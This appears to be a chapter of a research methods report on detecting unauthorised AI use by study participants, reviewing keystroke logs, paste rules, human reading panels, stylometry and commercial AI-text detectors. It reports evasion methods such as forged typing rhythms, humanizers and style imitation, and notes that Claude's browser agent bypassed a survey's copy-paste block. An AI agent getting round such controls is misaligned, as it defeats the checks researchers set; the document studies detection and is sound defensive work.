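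Paraphrasing is harder to detect than word-for-word copying. In *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025) had 69 supervised students write answers unaided, paraphrase ChatGPT's answers and copy them word for word. Their best classifier correctly labelled all of the copied work, 83% of the paraphrased work and 95% of the unaided work. If 10 of 100 participants paraphrased a chatbot and the rest worked unaided, a classifier with these rates would flag at least eight of the ten and about four of the others, so up to a third of those flagged would be innocent.

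Results also get worse when the task changes. When Roh and colleagues trained classifiers on the timing of individual keys in undemanding questions and tested them on demanding ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Classifiers that used pauses, bursts and revisions stayed more accurate, at 81% to 87%.

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, found a similar pattern. They report F1 scores, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. One of their classifiers scored 91% on copied ChatGPT answers and 76% on paraphrased ones. When they trained it on two older collections of typing data and tested it on the ChatGPT data, it scored 72%. Flagging everybody would score 67% if half of the work were assisted, so a classifier trained on another study's data may be nearly useless.

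Mehta and colleagues also wrote a program that forges typing rhythms. Two of their three classifiers misclassified more than 90% of the forgeries until the team retrained them on forged examples. Few participants would go to that much trouble, though a software engineer could easily get an AI system to write such a program.

Davalos and Zhang (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* They analysed 1,447 sessions in which people wrote with suggestions from the language model GPT-3, and 219 programming records, some with AI and some without. No public dataset showed people pasting in a whole AI answer and then tidying it up, so they simulated this. Their classifier caught nearly all of the simulated cases and wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of the real sessions. Even a simple rule that flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters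 caught 97% of the simulated writing and flagged 1.7% of the real writing.

Davalos and Zhang acknowledge that these figures are partly circular, because they built the simulation around large pastes. Pasting in smaller chunks reduced detection to 82.5%, and patient retyping would defeat any method based only on timing. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing ordinary AI assistance from work with little or no AI. Davalos and Zhang see this as desirable because many courses allow some AI use, but it is a serious gap for an uplift study, where the control arm allows none.

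Researchers also can't tell from a log where an idea came from. The students who paraphrased had ChatGPT's answer next to them as they typed, but a participant who asks a chatbot for a plan, closes the window and writes the answer will pause, delete and reorder like anybody else. On a hard task, the plan may be most of what the chatbot contributes.

### How teachers and examiners use these records

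Some programming teachers collect typing logs mainly as a deterrent. Roh and colleagues describe a study by Hart and colleagues of an introductory course in which students had to hand in a keystroke log with their code. Students said they felt less tempted to plagiarise, and actual plagiarism fell slightly. Most students viewed the system positively, but some reported anxiety or worried about their privacy.

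The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept for admission, uses typing and mouse data to look for people who are copying out text. Niu (2025) explains in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* that the software refers suspected cases to human proctors.

A document history is a cruder record that doesn't usually preserve short pauses. Word processors such as Google Docs save earlier versions of a file, so a teacher can see whether an essay grew over several evenings or appeared in one step. There seem to be no published error rates for teachers who judge authorship this way, so it would be risky to treat a history as more than a reason to ask questions. The programming records that Davalos and Zhang analysed were also only snapshots, taken every 15 to 45 seconds, but they were detailed enough to expose a large simulated paste.

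### Catching pasted answers

Xu and Malkin relied mainly on paste records in their privacy survey, which showed how much AI use differs between recruitment platforms. They ran five versions of the survey in July and August 2025, with 250 participants in total.

| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
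| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, copy and paste blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 27.5% |

Merely counting pastes would have flagged too many people. Leaving out the blocked version, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted something at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for more specific behaviour. They suspected anyone who

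- copied at least ten words of the survey and also pasted at least ten words from outside it
- pasted at least once for every open-ended question, which also catches people who give a chatbot a screenshot
- pasted text containing a phrase from a chatbot's own interface, such as the "Ask ChatGPT" button
- admitted using AI.

All 150 people on Prolific said they hadn't used AI, including the five whom the paste rules flagged. On Mechanical Turk, 19 of the 49 people who took the ordinary version admitted using AI, and the paste rules had flagged 17 of them. Some of the 19 may have been clicking at random.

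Xu and Malkin didn't know who had really used AI. They devised the rules after examining the responses, and the rules then flagged everyone they had marked as suspicious by hand. This shows only that the rules match their own judgement. The five people on Prolific may have lied, or the rules may have been wrong about them. An earlier pilot had randomly assigned 88 students to use AI or not, but the students behaved too differently from online participants for the pilot to show whether the rules were accurate.

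The samples are also small. With four suspects out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%, and the differences between the three Prolific versions could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the accounts may have belonged to the same operation.

Other signals were weaker. People who switched browser tabs at least as many times as there were open-ended questions were more likely to be suspects, but this test had an F1 score of only .545. The number of mouse clicks was almost the same in both groups. Suspects had a longer median time than other people (607 seconds against 372), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did worse on a reading comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, with 67% correct against 91%. These comparisons are hard to interpret because 41 of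 the 46 suspects came from Mechanical Turk, so some of the differences may be between the two platforms and have little to do with AI.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a more direct check on a larger sample, 928 Prolific participants from May to July 2025. Software flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed the answer. They concluded that about 9% had used AI or some other outside source despite measures to deter it, close to the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on the same platform. In simulations, cheating at that rate shrank measured effects by 10% and raised the required sample by up to 30%, roughly in line with the dilution formula.

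Comparing key presses with text length is a good basic check because it doesn't depend on a theory of how people think as they write. If 400 characters appear after 60 key presses, the participant didn't type them one by one. They may have used dictation, though, or copied text from another document.

### Blocking copy and paste

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had mixed results. About 29% of the answers were poor, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Typing data were missing for seven of the 51 people, which had not happened in any other version. These seven had probably altered or disabled the script that blocked copying and pasting and logged typing, which would have let them paste freely. One participant, asked whom they would like to have dinner with, gave a 72-word answer praising the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

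Suspected use was much lower than in the ordinary version, but the two figures aren't comparable because the main rules no longer worked with pasting blocked, and Xu and Malkin had to judge each response by hand. In the earlier summarising experiment on Prolific, blocking copy and paste hardly changed estimated AI use unless the researchers also asked people not to use AI.

Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording when participants use it. This seems right for most human baselines too. Pasting is an obvious sign, but a participant who can't paste may retype the answer, which takes a trained classifier to detect. Blocking paste makes more sense when the answers are long enough that retyping them would take real effort.

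AI agents that operate a web browser leave different traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three agents attempt the survey 270 times. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers. Claude's agent bypassed the block and produced text without ordinary keyboard events, although the log showed mouse movements. Gemini's agent refused every time. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Claude's agent also refused, and Perplexity's completed only 7 of 30 attempts. Newer agents may behave differently, but text that appears without any typing or pasting is still worth investigating.

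### Safeguards in a 2026 writing experiment

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) combined several of these measures. They recruited 200 people on Prolific to write a short story and 400 to write a product pitch, and gave half of each group an AI assistant. Participants had to work in full-screen mode and couldn't switch tabs or paste from outside the window. The software saved the text every five seconds and tracked mouse and keyboard activity. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who was inactive for six 30-second periods despite warnings.

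None of this prevents someone from reading a chatbot's answer off a phone and typing it in. Jo and Raghavan therefore also looked at the writing patterns afterwards and excluded "abnormally confident" sessions, in which people rarely paused or went back. This pattern fits someone copying from a phone, but it also fits a fluent writer who used the story task's five-minute planning period well. Excluding these sessions only from the control arm could remove fluent writers from it and exaggerate the uplift. It would be safer to treat the pattern as a reason to ask the participant about their work.

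The inactivity rule would also work poorly for long, difficult tasks. An expert may think for ten minutes without touching the keyboard, and penalizing such pauses would encourage pointless typing.

### Code, laboratory work and multiple-choice questions

For programming tasks, a useful record includes typing and pasting in the editor, accepted completions, regular snapshots of the files, test runs and commits. Commits alone leave out too much, because many programmers commit only when something works. The finished code is also poor evidence, because participants may have rewritten most of what an AI system contributed before they submit it. Davalos and Zhang found that 93% of the characters AI inserted into prose remained in the final version, but only 14% of accepted code completions remained intact.

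Beginners rarely insert large blocks of text. In records from a 2019 programming course, before AI assistants were common, only 0.2% of students' work contained an insertion of more than 100 characters. Professionals paste much more, for example when they move a function between files or copy an example from documentation. The log should therefore record where pasted text came from, or at least whether the participant copied it from the same project. It should also record file changes made outside the editor, since a coding agent can rewrite a file without any key presses.

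Laboratory work leaves fewer traces of this kind. An electronic notebook can save versions of each entry, and instruments often record when someone used them. Reviewers could compare the two to see whether a participant wrote up a step before or after doing it. They also have reason to ask about a complete, polished protocol if the participant who wrote it was confused the day before. But neither record will show that a participant asked a chatbot at home and remembered the answer.

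Multiple-choice tasks produce almost no typing. *Preserving the integrity of study behaviour in online retrieval practice (2025)* describes the same problem for short answers, which give too little keystroke data to identify a learner easily. Researchers can still record the time spent on each question, changes of answer, copying of the question text and switches to other windows. Prolific warns researchers that home-made checks of typing speed or window focus are unreliable and wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Asking participants to type a sentence or two of reasoning for a few of the questions would produce some typing to record, but would take extra time.

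### A minimal logging protocol

Most studies don't need a trained classifier. A basic version could work as follows.

1. **Get consent for the specific data.** Participants in *Can You See Me Think? (2025)*, a study of feedback on writing, knew about the logging and could opt out at any time. Xu and Malkin told people that they would record what they typed and where they clicked.
2. **Collect as little as possible.** Log only the study's own window. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording whether people type or paste and leaving out sensitive content. Exact key timings need particular care, since Mehta and colleagues cite research in which 100 key presses were enough to identify one person among 1,000.
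3. **Rule out innocent explanations in advance.** Ask participants to write in the study's editor, without dictation or drafts elsewhere, and give them a space for notes. Anyone who needs dictation should be able to use it, with a note in the record.
4. **Test the log at the start.** Have each participant type one sentence and paste another, and check that both events appear.
5. **Fix the rules before collecting data.** For written answers, these might flag any outside paste of ten words or more, and any answer with far fewer key presses than characters. Try them on planted cases from the same task, including fluent writers and people working in a second language, to see how often they are wrong.
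6. **Check for missing data every day.** Record each gap and ask about it promptly, because a browser fault and a disabled script can look the same.
7. **Let participants see and explain their record.** Davalos and Zhang recommend this for students, and think a flag should start a conversation and never serve as a verdict.

Logging, like other supervision, should be the same in both arms of an uplift study, although participants in the treatment arm may paste from the AI system.

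Missing logs can matter as much as suspicious ones. Suppose a team will tolerate AI use by up to 11% of its control group. It flags three of 60 control participants and has no log for another four. If all three flags are correct, known AI use is 5%. If the four without logs also used AI, the rate is nearly 12%, above the tolerance even before counting anyone the rules missed.

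## Asking human readers to spot work that is not the participant's own

A typing log can't show where an idea came from, and many studies have no log, but researchers can still ask readers to judge whether the participant produced the finished work. In two experiments, university markers who didn't know to look for bought assignments missed all of them. Markers who did know caught about 60%, or about 80% after training, but they also suspected some honest students. Readers' accuracy at spotting AI-written text ranges from chance to near perfect, and seems to depend heavily on their own experience with AI.

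### Markers with no warning

In *Ghostwriters guaranteeing grades?*, Lines (2016) bought 26 history essays from 13 ghostwriting websites and had three academics grade them. The academics believed they were reading real students' work, and none became suspicious. By average grade, 11 of the 13 undergraduate essays and seven of the 13 master's essays passed. One essay at each level earned a high distinction, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016).

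In Capstone Editing's *Universities Fail to Deal with the Newest Form of Plagiarism*, Lines reports that 24 of the 26 essays had referencing errors. Some title pages still had blanks where the student's name should go, and some files listed another person as their creator. Lines thinks that a marker with 200 papers to grade in three days puts these warning signs down to carelessness.

In *Contract cheating in UK higher education*, Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) gave two bought assignments to ten academics, none of whom detected that the work was bought. Grades ranged from 40 to 75 for the first assignment and from 50 to 85 for the second. The academics noticed real weaknesses, criticising the first for not directly answering the question and the second for having too few real-world examples, but they attributed these to the student.

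Both experiments therefore found a sensitivity of zero. Neither could measure specificity, because the markers read no genuine student work.

### When markers know to look

Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith, of Deakin University in Australia, ran the first test in which markers knew they were looking for bought work. Seven experienced markers each read the same 20 second-year psychology assignments, six of which the researchers had bought (Deakin University, *Buyer beware*, 2017). The markers flagged 62% of the bought work and only 4% of the genuine work. Some of them caught all six, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Undetectable’ ghostwriters rumbled by markers* (2017).

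The larger follow-up, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), involved 15 markers in psychology, nutrition, marketing and biology. Each read 20 assignments from their own course, again including six bought ones, then attended a three-hour workshop and read 20 new assignments. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows how reliable the flags would be if only one assignment in ten were bought.

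| | Bought work flagged | Genuine work flagged | Positive predictive value | The same at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) | 4 of 98 (4%) | 87% | 63% |
| Follow-up, before training | 52 of 90 (58%) | 36 of 210 (17%) | 59% | 27% |
| Follow-up, after training | 74 of 90 (82%) | 27 of 210 (13%) | 73% | 42% |

Even a trained marker working alone would flag more innocent participants than cheats if only a tenth of participants cheated. The pilot's much better specificity came from one course, and the follow-up didn't reproduce it.

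In the workshop, markers from the same course debated four assignments that had been especially hard to judge, for up to 20 minutes each. After each debate, they found out whether the assignment was bought and noted what they could learn from it. They then spent an hour drawing up a shared list of warning signs.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the small improvement in specificity was not. Because the study had no comparison group, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith can't rule out that practice alone helped, or that the second batch was easier. They also had to assume that the students who donated work had written it themselves.

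Results varied widely between courses. The two marketing markers caught a third of the bought work before the workshop and all of it afterwards, with no false positives. But each detection rate rests on only 12 judgements of bought work. A team shouldn't assume that any of these rates apply to its own task.

### A forced choice on television

The American programme *Good Morning America* ran a test that seems to contradict the Deakin results. Four former college admissions officers and directors read five application essays, one of which the programme had bought. None of the four picked it, as CRADLE's *Don’t believe Good Morning America* recounts. (CRADLE is the Deakin centre where Dawson works.)

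This result is very weak evidence of how well people detect bought work. If all four had guessed, the chance that none of them would pick the right essay would have been 0.8⁴, or 41%. They also had no course content or assignment instructions to compare the essays with.

The forced-choice format also differs from marking. The reader has to pick one item from each set, so every miss is also a false accusation. The four panelists wrongly flagged four of the 16 genuine essays they read between them, a false positive rate of 25%, but they weren't allowed to leave a set unflagged. A marker who judges each assignment separately can flag any number of them, including none, so researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity independently.

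Forced choices can also make readers seem more accurate than they are. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people were more accurate when comparing an AI text with a human one than when judging single texts. Researchers checking a control arm rarely have a pair known to contain one of each. If they asked readers to pick the most suspicious submission in every set of five, readers would flag one per set even if nobody had used AI.

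### Which clues still work

The Deakin markers mostly noticed that bought work didn't fit the course. In the pilot, they often suspected an assignment because it didn't answer the question, didn't follow the instructions or lacked psychological theory. Sutherland-Smith, Dawson and Dullaghan (2018), in *How to detect contract cheating*, add that some writers used medical theories of development when the task required psychological ones. Bought work often left out tables, figures, personal reflections and theorists the course had covered.

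Most of these are signs that the writer was hurried and hadn't taken the course. A current AI model is less likely to leave them, because a participant can paste in the full instructions and any reading material, and the model will usually produce every section requested. A wrong disciplinary frame may still reveal AI use if the study depends on something the model never received, such as a laboratory demonstration, because the model may use the standard textbook method instead.

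Work can also look suspicious because it is too good. Markers at the University of Reading were advised to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", covered mostly untaught material, or cited sources that didn't support the claims. In an uplift study with novices, researchers can reasonably ask about unexplained expert knowledge. This sign is useless in an expert baseline, where participants are supposed to have such knowledge. Excluding participants for it is also risky, because the honest participants it catches will be the strongest ones.

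Frequent users of AI learn to recognise other clues in the wording of AI text, but these weaken when someone rewrites the answer. The ideas may still be recognisable. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that some AI models can often tell when a person has written up a model's ideas in their own words, but the study did not test human readers.

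Dawson and Sutherland-Smith decided not to publish their markers' lists of warning signs, partly because lists from different courses had more differences than similarities. That variation is a good reason for a research team to compile its own list from examples of its own task.

### Readers and AI-written text

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) ran a test with AI similar to the one Lines had run with ghostwriters. In summer 2023 they used fake student accounts to submit 63 almost unedited answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 to five take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading, alongside 1,134 real submissions.

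The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, flagged four of the 63 AI answers (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. On average, the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' answers. The experiment couldn't measure specificity because nobody knew which of the real students had used AI.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They paid freelancers to judge whether AI had written English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from American publications and half from AI models given the same headlines. Four people who never used AI, or never used it for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing flagged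 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones.

Those five then read four more batches, for a total of 300 articles. Their majority vote was right on 299, and the one error was an AI article they judged to be human. They had no training or feedback, and for some articles the researchers had the AI text paraphrased or told the model how to avoid the usual signs.

Individual readers were less dependable. One of the five caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, but only 17% of those by a newer one, o1-Pro, and none of the o1-Pro articles written to sound human. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the last batch.

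These five people may also be better than most frequent users. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them after the first, who had similar experience, did almost perfectly. The results show that very good readers exist, but a team still has to test the readers it hires.

The readers most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" or "testament", followed by predictable sentence patterns. They also noticed quotations in which every expert talked the same way. Experience helped them interpret these clues, whereas inexperienced readers thought that any fancy word or neutral tone pointed to AI, and wrongly expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI.

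Subject expertise doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI-written text reliably. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, asked five specialists in medical simulation to sort article introductions into five categories, from entirely human to entirely AI. They chose the right category 19% of the time, about the same as the 20% expected from guessing. In 13 of their 30 judgements of entirely human text, they said AI had written all of it. Choosing between five degrees of assistance is harder than making a yes-or-no judgement, but it is closer to the problem of detecting a participant who uses AI for only part of a task.

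Other educators have done slightly better than chance. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators judged four short reflections each and got an average of 2.7 right, compared with the two expected from guessing.

### Why the results differ

A specific warning probably makes a large difference to detection. Unwarned markers caught none of the bought work in two experiments, while warned markers caught about 60%. The markers and assignments also differed, so the warning may not account for the whole difference. General awareness doesn't appear to have the same effect, since almost all the Reading markers knew that students might use AI and some had received guidance on suspicious answers. They were also marking real exams, where a flag could start a misconduct case. The Deakin markers only had to fill in a spreadsheet,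 as readers in a research study would.

A warning doesn't help people who don't know what AI text looks like, as the inexperienced freelancers and the simulation specialists show. Feedback can help. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, so a study team has little reason to trust a reader's confidence before testing whether it tracks accuracy.

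Longer texts should offer more clues, but these studies don't show how much length matters. The Reading markers flagged four of the 46 sets of short answers and none of the 17 essays, which were meant to be about 1,500 words each. The markers' lack of suspicion probably mattered more than length.

Voting helps when readers make different mistakes. The five frequent AI users relied on different clues, so four of them could outvote the one o1-Pro fooled. If three readers each had the accuracy of the trained Deakin markers and made their errors independently, a majority vote would catch just over 90% of assisted work and wrongly flag about 5% of genuine work. If 10% of all work were assisted, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 42% for one reader to about 69%. Real readers will gain less, because an unusually formal writer may mislead all of them. Voting also doesn't help when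 all the readers are guessing.

### Setting up a reading panel

At least three people who know the task and regularly use AI for the same kind of work should read each submission. The researchers should tell them that some submissions may involve forbidden AI use, but not how many. For every submission, each reader says yes or no to whether they suspect such use, rates their confidence, and identifies the passage that prompted any suspicion. Readers shouldn't see one another's answers until everyone has finished, or the first confident opinion may sway the rest.

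Readers need practice on the study's own task before they start. The team can run the task through several current models, telling some to write like a hurried participant, and mix the results with work from closely supervised pilot participants. Readers judge each example and find out immediately whether they were right. The difficult cases are worth discussing as a group, as in the Deakin workshop. The team will need to replace the practice examples when new models come out, since a reader who was good at spotting GPT-4o's output might miss its successor's.

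The team should then hide fresh planted cases among the real submissions. Some should be wholly AI-written, some paraphrased, and some done by a person who used AI for one difficult step. Xu and Malkin marked suspicious survey answers by hand but, without planted cases, had no way to tell how often they were right. Even 20 assisted cases give only a rough estimate. If readers catch 16 of them, their true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

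Readers shouldn't know which arm a submission came from, because they might look for AI everywhere in one arm and ignore it in the other. In an uplift study, mixing the two arms also provides extra test cases, because logs record who in the treatment arm used AI. But these cases may be easier to spot than hidden use, because people with permission have no reason to disguise it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all the writers had the same chatbot, but some knew that detection software would check their text. When 251 judges compared pairs of texts, they picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The effect is small, but it suggests that some people do disguise their AI use.

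Keeping detection separate from scoring also makes sense. A grader who suspects AI use might mark the work down, which would change the study's result before the team had decided whether the suspicion was justified.

Paying people to read short written answers is fairly cheap. Russell and colleagues paid readers $2 per article, and at that rate three readers could each check 60 submissions for a total of $360. Longer reports would cost more, and readers have almost nothing to judge in multiple-choice answers. The experiments described here all used prose, so they provide no error rate for programmers trying to spot AI-written code. A team that asks programmers to do this will have to estimate the rate entirely from its planted cases.

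## Comparing writing style and running AI-text detectors

Software can compare a submission with other texts faster and more consistently than a panel of readers. Stylometry tests whether a particular person wrote a text, while an AI-text detector estimates whether a language model did. If a participant's brother wrote an essay, stylometry should show that the style doesn't match the participant's, but a detector should not flag it. A participant's own draft, polished by a chatbot, may match the participant's style and still be flagged by a detector. The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on long, unedited prose, but neither method works well on the short answers, code and multiple-choice responses that many capability studies collect.

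### Measuring a person's writing style

Stylometry relies heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "but". People use them in every text, whatever the subject, and rarely choose them consciously. A research team would apply it in four steps:

1. Have each participant write something under supervision.
2. Count how often each function word appears per 1,000 words, both in this sample and in the later submission.
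3. Combine the differences into a single distance.
4. Flag submissions whose distance exceeds a threshold.

One common distance is Burrows's Delta. For each word, it takes the difference between the two rates and divides it by the standard deviation of that word's rate across all participants, so that rare words count as much as common ones. Delta is the average of the results. The invented example below uses four words, although real analyses usually use a hundred or more.

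| Word | Supervised sample (per 1,000 words) | Submission (per 1,000 words) | Standard deviation across participants | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 52 | 65 | 10 | 1.3 |
| of | 24 | 36 | 6 | 2.0 |
| and | 33 | 29 | 5 | 0.8 |
| but | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The last column adds up to 6.6, so Delta is 6.6 / 4, or 1.65. If word rates follow a bell curve, texts by two randomly chosen participants would have an average Delta of about 1.1. So this submission differs more from the participant's own sample than another participant's writing typically would.

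To set the threshold, the team can calculate Delta between two supervised pieces by each pilot participant. If 95% of these same-person pairs have a Delta below, say, 1.2, flagging anything above 1.2 should give a specificity of about 95%. The team can measure sensitivity by planting pieces written by other people and by chatbots.

Short texts make Delta unreliable. In a 200-word answer, one extra "but" changes that word's rate by 5 per 1,000, which moves Delta in the example by about 0.6. In a 5,000-word report, one extra "but" would hardly matter. Chance also moves the rate of "the" in a 200-word answer by around 17 per 1,000 in either direction, which is more than the typical difference between people.

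A change of topic or format can look like a change of author. Technical reports tend to use "the" and "of" more than personal emails do, whoever writes them. If the supervised sample is about a participant's hobbies and the submission is a laboratory protocol, honest work may exceed the threshold, so the sample should come from the same kind of task as the submission.

Few people could imitate somebody else's use of a hundred function words. A chatbot makes imitation easier, because a participant can paste in their own writing and ask for an answer in the same style. A team that plans to rely on stylometry should include answers written this way among its planted cases.

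*Can software improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen, 2019) tested an early version of Turnitin's Authorship Investigate, which compares a student's submission with their previous work. Twenty-four experienced markers from five courses each received 20 assignments, six of which had been bought. They judged each assignment, then saw the software's report and could change their minds. Their accuracy at detecting bought work rose from 48% to 59%, with no significant difference in false positives.

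That gain is modest. It amounts to about 16 more detections across 144 judgements of bought work, and the markers still missed about four in ten. Some of the gain may have come from taking a second look, since every marker saw the reports. In the earlier Deakin study, a three-hour workshop raised sensitivity by more than twice as much, though with different markers and assignments.

### How AI-text detectors work

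Many detectors use the fact that language models write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. They run a text through a language model and calculate how probable each word was, given the words before it. They summarise the result as perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If the words have a typical (geometric mean) probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Some detectors also measure burstiness, or how much the predictability varies across the text.

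Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI texts. They can pick up patterns that nobody specified in advance, but it is harder to tell why they flagged a text. Two of the best-known commercial detectors are GPTZero, which uses perplexity and burstiness, and Pangram, which is a classifier.

Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, warns against asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-written, because this produces many false positives and false negatives. A watermark, a statistical pattern that an AI developer adds to a model's output, would be better evidence. But watermarking requires the developer's cooperation, and modest paraphrasing can remove the pattern. A missing watermark also doesn't rule out AI use, since the participant may have used a model without one.

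### What went wrong in 2023

Early detectors often mistook simple English for AI output. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged about 61% of these essays on average, but were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had particularly low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

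Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues tested 14 detectors in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) and concluded that the tools were neither accurate nor reliable.

Later evidence on non-native writers is more mixed. Turnitin replied that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for them only on texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Hao cites two studies with much more data, in which carefully developed detectors showed no such bias. But developers who build a detector for one test can train it on essays from that test, which a research team using a general product cannot do.

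Many free detectors are still unusable. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged every manuscript, another flagged 93%, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%. Four flagged fewer than 1%, but flag rates on human writing don't measure how much AI text those four would catch.

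Professional editors had revised each manuscript, which changed the detectors' results inconsistently. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% of the manuscripts before editing and 32% after, while a classifier called MAGE flagged 17% before and 8% after. People wrote both versions, so the detectors must have been responding to style.

### Error rates of current commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by each of four AI models. At a threshold of 0.5, the free detector flagged 95% of the human passages as AI. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, flagged none of them at the same threshold and missed 1% to 3% of the AI passages, depending on the model.

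The table shows how the errors of two of the commercial products changed with text length. Each range covers the different kinds of text and, for missed AI text, the four models.

| Text | Pangram: human text flagged | Pangram: AI text missed | GPTZero: human text flagged | GPTZero: AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (about 800–1,000 words) | 0% | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0–3% |
| Blogs and news (about 200–460 words) | 0–0.1% | 0–1% | 0.5–1% | 0–5% |
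| Reviews (about 80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% | 0–2% | 1–2% | 0.5–7% |
| Under 50 words | 0–3% | 0–22% | 0–3% | 0–44% |

The figures for the three longer groups are somewhat optimistic, because Jabarian and Imas knew which passages were AI-written and chose the threshold that worked best for each kind of text. The highest miss rates for very short texts come from only nine news snippets per model. Even so, the table suggests that a good detector can be useful for answers of a few hundred words but is unreliable on a single sentence.

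Each of these passages was written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found very different results for partial AI use in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which tested abstracts of academic papers. They had an AI model improve the prose of some abstracts and write others from scratch, given only the article. They then ran all the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. The table shows the share flagged among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots existed.

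| Version | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, with prose improved by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues consider it unfair that detectors flag so many of the improved abstracts, because many universities allow students to polish their own writing with AI. In a control arm that forbids all AI use, those flags would be correct, but researchers who relied on them could still misjudge the size of the problem. If graders score the ideas and ignore the prose, a participant who used AI only to improve the wording barely affects the result, but may be as likely to be flagged as someone whose AI use affected it much more.

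The evidence on humanizers conflicts. When Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT, Pangram still missed at most 5% of the AI text in any category, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer on a different kind of text, and Pangram missed nearly everything. They didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning, so some may have been useless as answers. It seems safest to assume that a determined participant can evade a detector.

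Evasion doesn't require special software either. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and a third commercial detector, Originality.ai, on passages of about 500 words. The detectors caught at least 99% of AI text written from a simple prompt. But when the AI model was given five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, they missed 10%, 11% and 18%. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

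Detectors also need updating as new models come out. Hao trained a separate detector on essays by each of several OpenAI models. Detectors trained on essays by GPT-4 and similar models generally did poorly on essays by GPT-5, but one trained on essays by all the models did very well on each of them. Research teams can't retrain a commercial detector, but they can give their own task to the models that participants are likely to use and test the detector on the answers.

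### Tasks that leave too little text

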